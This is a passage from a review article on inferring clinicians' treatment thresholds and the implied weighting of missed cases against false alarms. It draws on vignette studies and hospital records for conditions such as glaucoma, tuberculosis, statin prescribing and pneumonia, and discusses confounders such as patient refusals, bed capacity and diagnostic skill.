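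The analysis changes when doctors can also order a test, as in Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) extends the inference to decision-makers who gather evidence step by step and stop when they have enough. The analyst must observe them in several settings and know the cost of the evidence they gather in each. Hospital records seldom show the cost of a test as the doctor saw it, which includes the patient's time and the risk of delay as well as the price.

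## What thresholds appear when clinicians judge written cases?

A vignette is a short written case. Study participants might read a patient's age, symptoms and test results, then say whether they would treat. Because researchers write the cases, they can set each patient's risk, place many cases near the likely threshold and show the same cases to every doctor, none of which they can do with hospital records. Clinicians' thresholds in vignette studies have ranged from almost 0% to 100%, and much of that range comes from differences between the cases rather than between the clinicians.

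### How the method developed

In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn describe Eisenberg and Hershey's 1983 method. Physicians read a case, chose to test, treat or do neither, and estimated the probability of disease. The researchers then added information about the patient and asked again. Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% probability and does nothing, then raises the estimate to 60% after a positive test and treats. The doctor's threshold must lie between 20% and 60%, which means the doctor considers a missed case between 0.67 and 4 times as costly as a false alarm.

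Each doctor therefore had a range of possible thresholds, which made groups hard to compare. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (Young, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1986) took the midpoint of each range and averaged the midpoints, so that ordinary statistical tests could be used. *Do Cardiologists Have Higher Thresholds for Recommending Coronary Arteriography Than Family Physicians?* (1987) compared 235 cardiologists and family physicians who judged hypothetical patients with chest pain, before and after an exercise test. The cardiologists had a higher threshold for arteriography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and recommended it for fewer patients.

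The advantage of asking doctors for their own probabilities is that a doctor who overestimates every risk, but acts on those estimates, still reveals the right cost ratio, because the threshold and the estimates are on the same scale. But doctors dislike giving such numbers, and Boland and Lehmann point out that thresholds measured this way are hard to compare, since one doctor may put a risk at 30% and another put the same risk at 50%.

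Hartz, McKinney and colleagues (1986), in *Stochastic Thresholds*, proposed treating the threshold as a probability distribution instead of a single number, because doctors in a group differ and a single doctor may be unsure where to set it. Each level of risk then has some chance of exceeding the threshold. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression is one way to put this idea into practice.

Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues (1992), in *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds and Its Application*, used such a curve but replaced the doctor's estimate with a probability calculated from published evidence. They tried the method on 127 real patients who had taken a treadmill test for coronary artery disease. A quarter of the physicians diagnosed possible or definite disease when the calculated probability was 24%, half did at 54% (95% confidence interval 43% to 70%), and three quarters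 did at 82%.

Patients who smoked or had a positive treadmill result were more likely to receive the diagnosis than their calculated probability alone would predict. Perhaps the doctors gave these facts more weight than the equation did. An analyst using the equation would then find a lower threshold for smokers, even if the doctors thought a missed case was equally bad for every patient. Later researchers applied the method to written cases, where they could choose the risks themselves.

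### Glaucoma specialists and raised eye pressure

Boland and Lehmann's contribution was to let doctors say they were unsure. They invited members of the American Glaucoma Society, which had about 500, and paid $150 for a 30-to-45-minute task. Fifty-eight doctors took part. The researchers excluded two who said they treated everyone with eye pressure above 21 mmHg, because those two were not deciding by overall risk, leaving 56 for the analysis.

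The 50 simulated patients had an average five-year glaucoma risk of 13.8%, close to the 14.3% in a group of real patients. Participants saw each patient's sex and six risk factors, including age, eye pressure and the thickness of the cornea, but not the calculated risk. The analysis grouped the answers "possibly no" and "possibly yes" with "unsure". Two doctors never gave any of these three answers, so an ordinary yes-or-no regression was enough to analyse their responses.

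The mean threshold was a 23% risk of glaucoma within five years, which implies a cost ratio of 3.3. A few high values pull up that mean, and the most common thresholds were between 10% and 20%, which imply ratios between 9 and 4. Earlier expert opinion had suggested treating at 15%, and a formal decision analysis had suggested 10%. Because the threshold is for a future risk of glaucoma, the ratio also reflects how well the doctors expect treatment to work.

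Thresholds varied so widely that some specialists would have treated nearly every patient in the set and others almost none. In the smooth distribution that Boland and Lehmann fitted to the thresholds, about two thirds of specialists fall between 10% and 33%, which correspond to ratios of 9 and 2. About one in six falls below that range, and about one in six above it.

The mean also depends on the three specialists who never recommended treatment, although they had said beforehand that they sometimes treat such patients. Their assigned thresholds were halfway between the highest risk in the set and 100%, so they must be above 50%. Without these three specialists, the mean would be about 22% or lower, but the typical range of 10% to 20% would hardly change.

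Boland and Lehmann measured how well each doctor's curve fitted in two ways. The concordance index averaged 0.81, so when a doctor gave different answers about two patients, the calculated risk ordered the pair correctly about four times in five. But R², which measures how much of the variation in the answers the risk accounts for, averaged only 0.40. The researchers suspect that doctors vary in how well they judge risk. The doctors may also have weighed the six risk factors differently from the calculator, which 31 of the 58 never used in their own practice. In either case, each threshold is an estimate of the risk around which a doctor's answers changed, and that change was fairly gradual.

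### Five common conditions in two countries

In 2015, Ebell and colleagues stated the probability of disease in the vignette so that clinicians didn't have to estimate it. A website drew the probability at random from a plausible range for each participant. American and Swiss clinicians, mostly in primary care, could rule the disease out, order a test or start treatment. The researchers then fitted two curves to estimate the test and treatment thresholds. The test threshold is the probability at which half of the clinicians stop ruling the disease out, and the treatment threshold is the probability at which half treat without testing. Two hundred clinicians gave 915 usable answers.

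| Condition | Test threshold (US / Swiss) | Treatment threshold (US / Swiss) |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 4.5% / 32% | 55% / 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or near it) | 3.8% / 0.7% | 76% / 58% |
| Pneumonia | somewhat higher in the US | 48% / 64% |
| Deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a leg vein) | 3.2% / 1.7% | no option to treat |
| Urinary tract infection | no option to rule out | 64% / 73% |

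The differences between the countries were statistically significant only for the influenza test threshold and the acute coronary syndrome treatment threshold. Ebell and colleagues suggest that Swiss doctors use rapid influenza tests and antiviral drugs less. They warn that the clot and urinary infection cases were hard to interpret, perhaps because they were poorly worded.

Putting these treatment thresholds into the formula from the first section would be a mistake, because a doctor in this study who declines to treat at 70% orders a test instead of sending the patient home. The threshold that would apply if no test existed lies somewhere between the test threshold and the treatment threshold. For American doctors and acute coronary syndrome, this means between 3.8% and 76%, so the cost ratio could be anything from 25 down to 0.3. Using 76% alone would give a ratio of 0.3, which would imply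 that a missed heart attack is less serious than a needless treatment.

Two features of the analysis also limit what we can infer about clinicians' values from the figures. Each clinician judged a given condition about once, so the curves describe the group and cannot show whether the variation comes from differences between doctors or from inconsistency within each doctor's judgments. The researchers also removed 37 answers, 4% of the total, that broke limits they had set in advance for good practice, for example by ruling out pneumonia at a stated probability of 60%. Some of these were probably slips, but four of the 78 Swiss doctors ruled out influenza at probabilities of 50% or more, and Ebell and colleagues think that they may not have believed in testing or treating influenza at all. Such an answer implies a low cost ratio, and discarding it makes the group look more inclined to act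 than it is.

### One disease in six situations

Boyles, Locatelli and colleagues (2017) applied the same technique to tuberculosis in *Determining clinical decision thresholds for HIV-positive patients suspected of having tuberculosis*. They received 165 replies to a survey with six scenarios, which differed in where the suspected disease was and whether the patient was clinically stable. The probability of tuberculosis again varied at random. Here the researchers estimated the "therapeutic threshold", which assumes that no further test is available, so the simple formula does apply.

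| Patient | Threshold if stable | Cost ratio | Threshold if unstable | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 79.6% | 0.26 | 3.4% | 28 |
| Outpatient, disease of the lungs | 74.5% | 0.34 | 29.1% | 2.4 |
| Possible meningitis | 51.4% | 0.95 | 0% | no upper limit |

The implied cost ratio is about a hundred times as high for an unstable inpatient as for a stable one. The clinicians' values had not changed between scenarios, but untreated tuberculosis can kill an unstable patient within days, while a stable one can usually wait for another examination. A ratio of 0.26 therefore need not mean that clinicians regard untreated tuberculosis as a quarter as bad as needless treatment. They may have been thinking of the harm of a short delay, with the option to treat later. The 0% threshold for unstable patients with possible meningitis is not an exact estimate either. Most clinicians treated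 these patients however low the stated probability was, so the data put no upper limit on the ratio.

Boyles and colleagues then calculated the thresholds that would apply if Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid molecular test, were available. Testing is worthwhile only if a positive result would lift the patient over the therapeutic threshold, and treating without testing makes sense only if a negative result would leave the patient above it. For stable inpatients, de Rooij and colleagues list a test threshold of 8.2% and a treatment threshold of 97%. In odds, the test, therapeutic and treatment thresholds are 0.089, 3.9 and 32, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 44 and a negative one divides them by about 8. All three thresholds come from a single cost ratio of 0.26. Putting 97% into the simple formula would wrongly give a ratio of 0.03, which is too low by a factor of more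 than eight.

Practical arrangements also affect thresholds. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* used Ebell's method for patients who consult a doctor remotely. The treatment threshold was similar to the American figure of 55%, but the test threshold was higher than the American 5%. This is probably because the doctor had to bring the patient in for an appointment to find out more, whereas in Ebell's cases the doctor had a rapid test in the office.

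*Estimation of therapeutic threshold for tuberculosis using adapted nominal group technique* (Keter, Van Heerden and colleagues, 2025) compared thresholds for clinic and community settings in South Africa and Lesotho. The 130 participants, including doctors, nurses and programme managers, judged ten stable patients who had come to a clinic and ten people whom a screening team had found in the community. The threshold was 27.7% in the clinic and 37.7% in the community, with cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.7. The clinic threshold was lower perhaps because people who seek help are more likely to be suffering and to welcome treatment. But when most of the same participants explicitly weighed the harms in group discussions, they arrived at about 38% for both settings.

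The referral threshold depends on the clinician as well as the situation. *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which 165 British general practitioners (GPs) judged patients with possible bowel cancer and, about a year apart, patients with possible cancer of the upper digestive tract. GPs who were more willing to refer patients for one cancer were also more willing to refer for the other, regardless of how well they could tell the cases apart.

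A cost ratio therefore depends on both the person and the situation. A tuberculosis program that applied the stable outpatients' threshold of 74.5% to everybody would leave an unstable inpatient with a 50% risk untreated, although more than half of Boyles's clinicians would have treated that patient even at a 4% risk.

### Does it matter how the case presents the risk?

Researchers can state the probability, as Ebell and Boyles did, or describe the patient and withhold it. If the doctor accepts a stated probability, the doctor and the analyst work from the same number, which meets one of the conditions in the previous section. But real patients do not come with a stated probability, and Ebell and colleagues concede that supplying one may have influenced the participants' judgment.

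De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, did not tell GPs the probability of disease. They wrote cases of sore throat and abdominal pain to match particular values of two clinical scores, and took each patient's probability from published studies of those scores. The Swiss and American GPs began to investigate possible appendicitis at a probability of 52% and to treat it at 69%. For streptococcal sore throat, the figures were 16% and 88%.

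The thresholds, taken literally, mean that these doctors would send home a patient with an even chance of appendicitis but test a sore throat when the probability is one in five. This is partly because a throat swab is quick and cheap, while appendicitis usually calls for a scan. The probabilities are also doubtful. They came from hospital studies in which even patients with the lowest appendicitis scores had a risk of almost 40%, and De Alencastro and colleagues accept that their test thresholds are too high as a result. The GPs put the probability in the right range in only 29% of appendicitis cases and 39% of sore throats, yet their decisions mostly agreed with clinical recommendations. They may have recognised a familiar kind of patient and known what to do without using a probability. A curve fitted to their decisions will still produce a threshold, but it is unclear whether that number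 describes any trade-off they made.

The tuberculosis studies suggest that the way a case is presented can greatly affect the threshold. For stable outpatients, the threshold was 74.5% among Boyles's clinicians, who read the probability of tuberculosis, and 27.7% among Keter's participants, who read a description of the patient. The corresponding cost ratios, 0.34 and 2.6, fall on opposite sides of 1. The studies also differ in other ways, since all of Boyles's patients had HIV and the participants were not the same. But if Keter's participants judged the described patients to be at higher risk than the expert panel did, that alone would lower their recovered threshold.

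Kostopoulou and colleagues tried both forms of presentation with the same doctors. Two hundred GPs judged nine patients with possible bowel cancer, then saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk and could change their answers. They kept their original referral decision 75% of the time. Otherwise, they moved away from referral 268 times and towards it 176 times. The share of "uncertain" answers fell from 16.2% to 13.1%. The stated risk therefore had a modest effect. The study could not have located a threshold precisely, because no patient had a risk between 2% and 5%. A doctor who referred everyone above that gap and nobody below it could have a cost ratio anywhere from 19 to 49. *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer*, which compares Baltic and Nordic doctors, uses cases with risks between 1.2% and 3.6%, where a threshold for cancer referral is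 more likely to lie.

### What written cases leave out

A wrong answer to a vignette harms no patient and leads to no complaint. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that the GPs in their study gave little or no weight to consequences for themselves or their practices. They also report that British GPs say health authorities press them to refer more patients, while hospitals tell them that they refer inappropriately. Such pressures could shift a doctor's threshold at work without affecting their answers to an online survey. This may help an analyst studying the doctor's values, but it may be a problem for one who wants to predict what the doctor will do.

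Participants may also give the answer they think a good doctor would give. The Baltic and Nordic survey was anonymous for this reason. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a vignette may recover the threshold in current guidelines instead of the one clinicians would choose. This probably happened in De Alencastro's study, where Swiss GPs had a treatment threshold of 100% for streptococcal sore throat, against 61% for Americans. The researchers attribute this to Swiss training, which recommends a rapid test even when infection is very likely. A threshold of 100% would otherwise imply that a missed infection does no harm.

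Written cases are also simpler than real consultations. A doctor reading one cannot ask a follow-up question, notice that someone looks unwell or arrange another visit. *Surveys in clinical research* (2026) observes that most of the evidence that vignettes validly measure clinicians' performance comes from low-risk conditions, and it recommends basing vignettes on real patients. That evidence is thinnest for emergencies, where missed cases matter most.

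The results may also depend on who answers. Boland and Lehmann's participants were about one in nine of the society's members and spent an average of 77% of their practice on glaucoma, so they do not represent ophthalmologists in general. Ebell's American participants came from conferences and professional networks. Doctors who volunteer for a study of decision-making may well be more comfortable with probabilities than their colleagues.

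These choices can change the threshold enough to matter for software. In *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, the clinicians' treatment threshold was 42.3%, while Ebell's clinicians had thresholds of 64% in the United States and 73% in Switzerland for the same condition. Ebell's participants could order a test instead of treating, which would push their threshold up. A developer who overlooked that and used the Swiss figure would build a system that weights a needless course of antibiotics almost three times as heavily as a missed infection.

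## What thresholds appear in real treatment records?

Hospital records contain decisions about actual patients, and far more of them than a survey could collect. Plasencia and colleagues fitted their 1992 curve to 127 people who had taken a treadmill test, whereas an electronic record system can supply thousands of cases. In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) proposed using such records to help set a risk model's cut-off, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They argue that before a hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, it can find out the score at which its own doctors have been acting.

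### Statin prescribing at Stanford

Their example is statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes. They studied 4,705 patients who had their cholesterol checked by primary care doctors at Stanford between 2009 and 2013, excluding people with diabetes or existing artery disease, for whom the decision does not depend on a risk score. They calculated each patient's ten-year risk of artery disease with the pooled cohort equations, an American formula published in 2013, and checked whether a doctor had prescribed a statin within 180 days. Doctors had prescribed one to 1,045 patients, or 22.2%. The median risk was 6.1% among these patients and 2.4% among the rest.

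Patel and colleagues then fitted two S-shaped curves to the probability of treatment, one using the risk itself and the other using its logarithm, which treats a rise from 2% to 4% the same as a rise from 10% to 20%. They compared the curves by Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual decision (1 for treatment, 0 for none), where lower is better. They preferred the logarithmic curve, which scored 0.159 against 0.165 for the linear one. But predicting 22.2% for every patient would score 0.173, and the logarithmic curve reduces that error by only about 8%, so the calculated risk explained little of the variation in who received a statin.

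Each curve gives two candidate thresholds. The first is the risk at which the predicted probability of treatment is 50%. The second, called the aggregate treatment rate threshold, is the risk at which that probability equals the overall treatment rate of 22.2%.

| Candidate threshold | Logarithmic curve | Cost ratio | Linear curve | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% point | 23.0% | 3.3 | 20.7% | 3.8 |
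| Treatment rate threshold | 3.6% | 27 | 5.9% | 16 |

Only the 50% point has a meaning in decision theory. If doctors treat a patient half the time, the two options presumably look about equally good to them, which is the situation the threshold formula describes. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment rate threshold has no such interpretation, so the ratio of 27 does not measure how anyone weighs the two errors.

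The treatment rate threshold depends on which patients come to the clinic. The two published thresholds are enough to reconstruct the logarithmic curve: the odds of treatment are roughly (risk/23%)^0.68. Doctors following this curve prescribe a statin to 26% of patients at a risk of 5%, 36% at a risk of 10%, and 48% at a risk of 20%. If these doctors moved to a clinic with older patients, followed the same curve, and treated 36% of patients overall, their treatment rate threshold would rise to 10% and the ratio would drop from 27 to 9, even though they would treat any given patient as before. The Youden index has the same defect of depending on the patient mix.

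The two thresholds are far apart at Stanford because the curve is so flat that doubling a patient's risk multiplies the odds of treatment by only 1.6. They would almost coincide if every doctor switched sharply from not treating to treating at the same risk. The choice between them is important for software because a cut-off of 23.0% would exclude more than half of the people to whom these doctors gave statins, while a cut-off of 3.6% would mean recommending statins at a level of risk where the doctors left almost four in five patients untreated.

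Patel and colleagues find some reassurance in published figures. Their 50% point is close to the 20% at which American guidelines classify a patient as high-risk, and 3.6% falls within the 3% to 4% range suggested by a cost-effectiveness analysis. This is weak support, because two numbers so far apart will often lie near some published figure. The guidelines also have lower categories starting at 5% and 7.5%. The 20% line marks the group for whom the guidelines document large benefits from intensive statin treatment, not the lowest risk at which a statin is worth taking.

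The thresholds barely moved after the equations came out. Among 23,291 patients seen after 2013, 20.8% received a statin, the 50% point was 23.7% and the treatment rate threshold was 3.9%. Patel and colleagues suggest that few doctors may have adopted the equations. They consider it an advantage that their method can find the score at which decisions change even if no one calculated the score.

However, the threshold may not correspond to anything the doctors had in mind. Before 2013, American guidelines told them to aim for cholesterol targets. An experiment with written cases, *Providing clinicians with a patient’s 10-year cardiovascular risk improves their statin prescribing* (2013), shows how much this differs from treating by overall risk. Without seeing the calculated risk, primary care doctors prescribed a statin more than 60% of the time for the two patients with the highest LDL cholesterol,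 whose overall risk was the lowest. Only 41% prescribed one for a 70-year-old man with lower cholesterol and a 21% risk, compared with 73% of doctors who saw his risk. Showing doctors the risk moved this patient from below the 50% point to above it, and there is no reason to think that it changed their values.

Patel and colleagues warn against adopting a recovered threshold without further checks. Doctors may be behind on the evidence, treat some groups of patients unfairly, or make so many diagnostic errors that the threshold is meaningless. A hospital that built the threshold into its software would make these habits permanent. Patel and colleagues recommend using the threshold as a reference for judging a proposed cut-off and to monitor whether practice changes after a model is introduced. Comparisons between groups also need care, because a model that underestimates risk in one group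 will make doctors appear to use a different threshold for that group.

### When doctors know more than the score

The 50% point can mislead even if doctors make no mistakes. Suppose a doctor has a cost ratio of 9 and so treats patients whose true risk is at least 10%. A calibrated model gives a group of patients a score of 20%, which is their average risk, but a quarter of them have a risk of 60% and the rest have a risk of 6.7%. The doctor can tell the two kinds of patient apart, perhaps by how ill they look, and treats only the high-risk quarter. An analyst who has only the scores sees the doctor treat 25% of patients at a score of 20%, and concludes that the 50% point must be higher than 20%.

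To see how much higher, suppose that at every score a quarter of the patients have three times the stated risk and the rest have a third of it. The larger group's true risk reaches 10% only at a score of 30%. The doctor treats at most a quarter of patients below that score and all of them above it. The 50% point is therefore 30%, and the analyst infers a cost ratio of 2.3 instead of 9.

The doctor treats half of the patients with a given score when their median true risk equals the threshold, whereas a calibrated score gives their mean true risk. If a few patients at very high risk pull the mean above the median, the threshold recovered from the 50% point is too high and the cost ratio is too low. A few patients at unusually low risk have the opposite effect. When most risks are a few per cent, as at Stanford, they can vary much further upwards than downwards, so 23.0% is more likely to be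 too high than too low.

Doctors often use relevant information that the score leaves out. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, for whom a standard nine-item score helps to decide who needs a hospital bed. Among patients with the same score, those whom doctors admitted were more likely to suffer a serious complication than those they sent home. This was true for most scores, including those just above and below the recommended cut-off.

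*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that if a model can predict a decision from the record almost with certainty, the decision cannot depend much on anything unrecorded. Restricting the analysis to such decisions does not solve the problem, though, because they are mostly clear-cut cases, and only borderline cases show where a threshold lies. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) instead models the unrecorded information, along with any testing that does not follow risk. To separate the two, it has to assume that doctors test mostly by risk, so the answer depends partly on that assumption.

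Better outcome data would help more. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) analyses antibiotic decisions in which every tested patient later gets a laboratory result, whatever the doctor prescribed. With such data, the analyst in the example above would find that, among patients with a score of 20%, 60% of those treated were ill, compared with 6.7% of those untreated. This would show that the doctor had extra knowledge and that the threshold lay between those two figures. Statin records don't allow this check, because the outcome takes years to appear and the drug changes it.

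Past treatment can also distort the risk score. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found that a history of asthma reduced the odds of death among pneumonia patients by 20%, probably because doctors treat patients with asthma more aggressively. A model trained on these outcomes underestimates how dangerous pneumonia would be for asthma patients without that care. Doctors who rightly keep treating them early will therefore appear to act at a very low risk, and an analyst will infer too high a cost ratio.

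### Patients who say no

A prescription requires the patient's agreement as well as the doctor's recommendation. *Assessment of Sex Disparities in Nonacceptance of Statin Therapy* (Brown, Chang and colleagues, 2023) studied 24,212 patients in Massachusetts with a clear need for a statin and found that 21.9% at first declined one. Women declined more often than men (24.1% against 19.7%). An analyst who overlooked these refusals would conclude that doctors had a higher threshold for women, even if they had made the same recommendations to both sexes.

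Refusals on this scale could account for much of the Stanford threshold. If 22% of the Stanford patients also declined a statin, whatever their risk, then doctors who recommended one to half of the patients at a given risk would have prescribed it to only 39% of them. The fitted curve reaches 39% at a risk of about 12%, so the 50% point for recommendations would be about 12% instead of 23%, and the cost ratio about 7 instead of 3.3. The true refusal rate may have been different, particularly as the Stanford patients were at lower risk and had less to gain.

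Patel and colleagues treat patients' preferences as part of what the threshold should capture, which is reasonable for describing local practice but causes a problem in software that advises doctors. Patients can still decline a statin after the software recommends it, so using a 23% cut-off would count their refusals twice.

To separate patients' refusals from doctors' values, an analyst needs a record of what the doctor recommended. Brown and colleagues found refusals mainly in free-text notes, using software that detected 87.5% of the documented ones, but many decisions are not documented. Sarraju, Coquet and colleagues (2022), in *Using deep learning-based natural language processing to identify reasons for statin nonuse*, examined patients in Stanford's health system who had artery disease. Of 21,508 with neither a statin prescription nor a listed statin allergy, 82% had no mention of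 statins in their notes around the time of diagnosis.

The researchers read the notes of 1,742 patients whose records did mention statins and found that 742 were already taking one, although the prescription data did not show it. Among the other 1,000, the notes gave the reason as a belief that cholesterol was under control in 17% of cases, patient preference in 15%, and muscle side effects in 14%. An analysis based on prescriptions alone would have counted all 1,742 as decisions not to treat. Pharmacy records from outside the hospital would identify the patients already taking a statin, but doctors would have to write down their recommendations to show which of the others they had advised to take one.

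### Beds, payment and lawsuits

Unlike statins, intensive care beds are often in short supply. *Trends in Severity of Illness on ICU Admission and Mortality* (2014) describes a hospital that added eight intensive care beds in 2006. Patients admitted to intensive care were abruptly less ill on average, and the proportion on a ventilator dropped from 52.6% to 44.8%. As on the five-bed ward described earlier, an analyst could mistake the effect of added capacity for a change in values.

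*Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* (2015) found that units with spare beds admitted more patients of both low and high severity than units where beds were scarce. When beds run short, doctors may turn away people who are too sick to benefit as well as those who can manage elsewhere. A single severity threshold cannot describe that pattern, even if it rises with scarcity. To separate the effect of capacity from doctors' values, an analyst needs to know how many beds and staff were available at the time of each decision. Decisions made when beds were plentiful then come closest to showing the doctors' own trade-off.

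Payment and legal risk change the consequences of an error for the doctor or hospital, but not for the patient. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied care in American military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue for negligence but their dependants can. Spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that fear of lawsuits makes doctors do more, which would lower the threshold recovered from their decisions and raise the cost ratio. That ratio would still describe the doctors' incentives correctly, but a builder who wanted to protect patients should not copy it.

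A fee for each procedure, or a quality rating that rewards treatment, could lower the threshold in the same way. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), who applied the 50% point to blood clot prevention in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, mention decades of hospital quality measures that favour treatment. The most useful data come from changes in payment or rating rules. If the 50% point moves after such a change while the patients and treatments stay the same, the movement measures the incentive's effect.

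Another possibility is to observe the same doctors away from these pressures. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians in Pennsylvania to work through a simulated shift and decide which injured patients to transfer to a trauma centre. They then examined the real records of 38 of these physicians. A physician's threshold in the simulation did not reliably predict their threshold in practice (correlation 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51). Circumstances at work may explain the weak correlation, but so may chance, since the typical physician saw only nine severely injured patients a year.

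The physicians also appeared far more reluctant to transfer patients in practice. In the simulation, they transferred 84% of severe injuries and 37% of minor ones. In a typical real year, a physician transferred 2 of 9 severely injured patients and 15 of 579 with minor injuries. But Mohan and colleagues calculate the threshold from the false positive rate alone, which ignores how common severe injuries are. Severe injuries made up half of the simulated injury cases and under 2% of the real ones. The slope formula from the first section accounts for this difference. It gives a cost ratio of roughly 1.7 in the simulation and 9 in practice, using these typical figures and the type of ROC curve that their measures assume. This rough estimate suggests that the physicians gave missed injuries more weight in practice than in the simulation, even though they transferred a much smaller share of their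 patients.

### Whose threshold is it?

In 2014, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence halved its recommended threshold for statins in England from a ten-year risk of 20% to 10%, which made it possible to test how closely doctors follow an official threshold. Pate, Emsley and van Staa (2020), in *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*, calculated the risk of everyone who started a statin before and after the change. Their average risk was 20.65% in the year before and 20.27% in the year after. The share of new users with risks between 10% and 20% grew a little, mostly because fewer people below 10% started treatment.

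English GPs were therefore not simply applying the official threshold. But their decisions may not directly reflect their values, because habit, doubts about the evidence or patients' reluctance could also have kept prescribing as it was. The study also shows that using only the risk scores doctors chose to record can mislead an analyst. Pate and colleagues conclude that GPs had mainly changed whose risk they recorded, not whom they treated. Among patients with a recorded score, the average risk fell from 21.85% to 18.65%, which could be mistaken for a response to the guideline, but the proportion of new statin users with a recorded score rose from 26% to 43% over the same period.

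When doctors do follow a rule, its effect may be visible in the data. Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death in pneumonia jumps when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, although the danger to an untreated patient should increase smoothly. They attribute such jumps to treatment rules based on round numbers. An analyst can look for the same jumps in treatment rates. An abrupt change at 80, with hardly any change between 81 and 90, would suggest a rule.

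The people who wrote the rule may not have weighed the two errors either. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that thresholds in practice have generally not come from Pauker and Kassirer's formula. It found no explanation in one tool's documentation for a cut-off of 1.7%, which is the same for all patients even though age and other illnesses may affect how much harm an error does. Inverting the formula would give a cost ratio of 58, but that ratio may not reflect anyone's judgment.

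Treatment records increasingly reflect software advice as well as doctors' own judgment. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) treats clinicians' decisions to override AI advice as implicit signals of their preferences. An analyst using ordinary treatment decisions has to know whether doctors were shown such advice. According to the 2024 version of the clot study, *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, the hospitals required doctors to use a risk calculator during the study period, though some declined its advice and ordered treatment without it. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of the calculator's influence, but doctors who bypass it may have had different thresholds to begin with. A hospital that wants to know its doctors' own threshold should therefore measure it before turning on the software.

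## Do clinicians who decide differently have different values or different skill?

Two doctors in the same emergency department may diagnose pneumonia at very different rates. The one who diagnoses it more often may consider missed cases worse than the other does, or may find it harder to tell who is ill. An analyst who knows only how often each doctor diagnoses pneumonia cannot separate these explanations, and may mistake a lack of skill for a difference in values. To separate them, the analyst also needs to know what happened to the patients.

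### Two radiologists with the same cost ratio

Suppose two radiologists each read the chest X-rays of 1,000 similar patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia. Both consider a missed pneumonia 6.71 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, so both diagnose it when its probability is at least 13%. Radiologist A reads X-rays more accurately than Radiologist B. The results below come from a model, explained later in this section, that economists fitted to data on real radiologists.

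| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 95 | 118 |
| Correct diagnoses | 46 | 36 |
| Needless diagnoses | 49 | 82 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 15 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 9% |

Radiologist B's ROC curve lies below A's. With odds of 18.6 to 1 against pneumonia and a cost ratio of 6.71, the best operating point on each curve is where the slope is 18.6/6.71, or about 2.8. A's curve rises steeply and then flattens, so its slope drops to 2.8 at a false positive rate of 5%. B's curve bends more gently and reaches that slope at 9%.

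B diagnoses more people because B is unsure about more of them. An X-ray that A can confidently call healthy may look ambiguous to B, who puts the probability of pneumonia at 15% and diagnoses it. With a threshold as low as 13%, B will often make the diagnosis when unsure. If needless diagnoses were the worse error, the threshold would be above 50%, and B's uncertainty would lead B to diagnose fewer people than A.

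An analyst who assumed B was as accurate as A would need a cost ratio of about 12 to explain B's 118 diagnoses. The analyst would then infer a threshold of about 7% instead of 13%, even though A and B have the same values.

### Assuming one of the differences away

Economists have often avoided this problem by assuming that doctors differ in only one respect. In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) studied why some doctors order more diagnostic imaging than others. They attributed the variation partly to how much patients stand to gain from a test and partly to doctors' tendency to test a given patient. Their model lets doctors set different thresholds but assumes that all doctors rank patients in the same order. Applied to A and B, that assumption would give the mistaken ratio of 12.

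In a study of births, Currie and MacLeod (2017), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, assumed the opposite, that doctors have the same preferences but differ in two kinds of skill. In their model, doctors who are better at performing a procedure use it more for everyone, while those who are better at making decisions use it less for low-risk patients and more for high-risk ones. This would correctly explain the difference between A and B. But if two equally accurate doctors disagreed about how bad a missed case is, anyone using the model would have to attribute their disagreement to skill.

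A surgeon who is better at operating does less harm in a needless operation and more good in a necessary one, and so has good reason to use a higher cost ratio and a lower threshold. Diagnostic skill doesn't change the ratio, because it changes neither the harm nor the benefit of the operation itself.

### Radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, allowed radiologists to differ in both values and skill. They started with 5.5 million chest X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 in emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, a US public health system for military veterans. After they removed repeat X-rays and radiologists with very few cases, 4.66 million X-rays remained, read by 3,199 radiologists at 104 local units.

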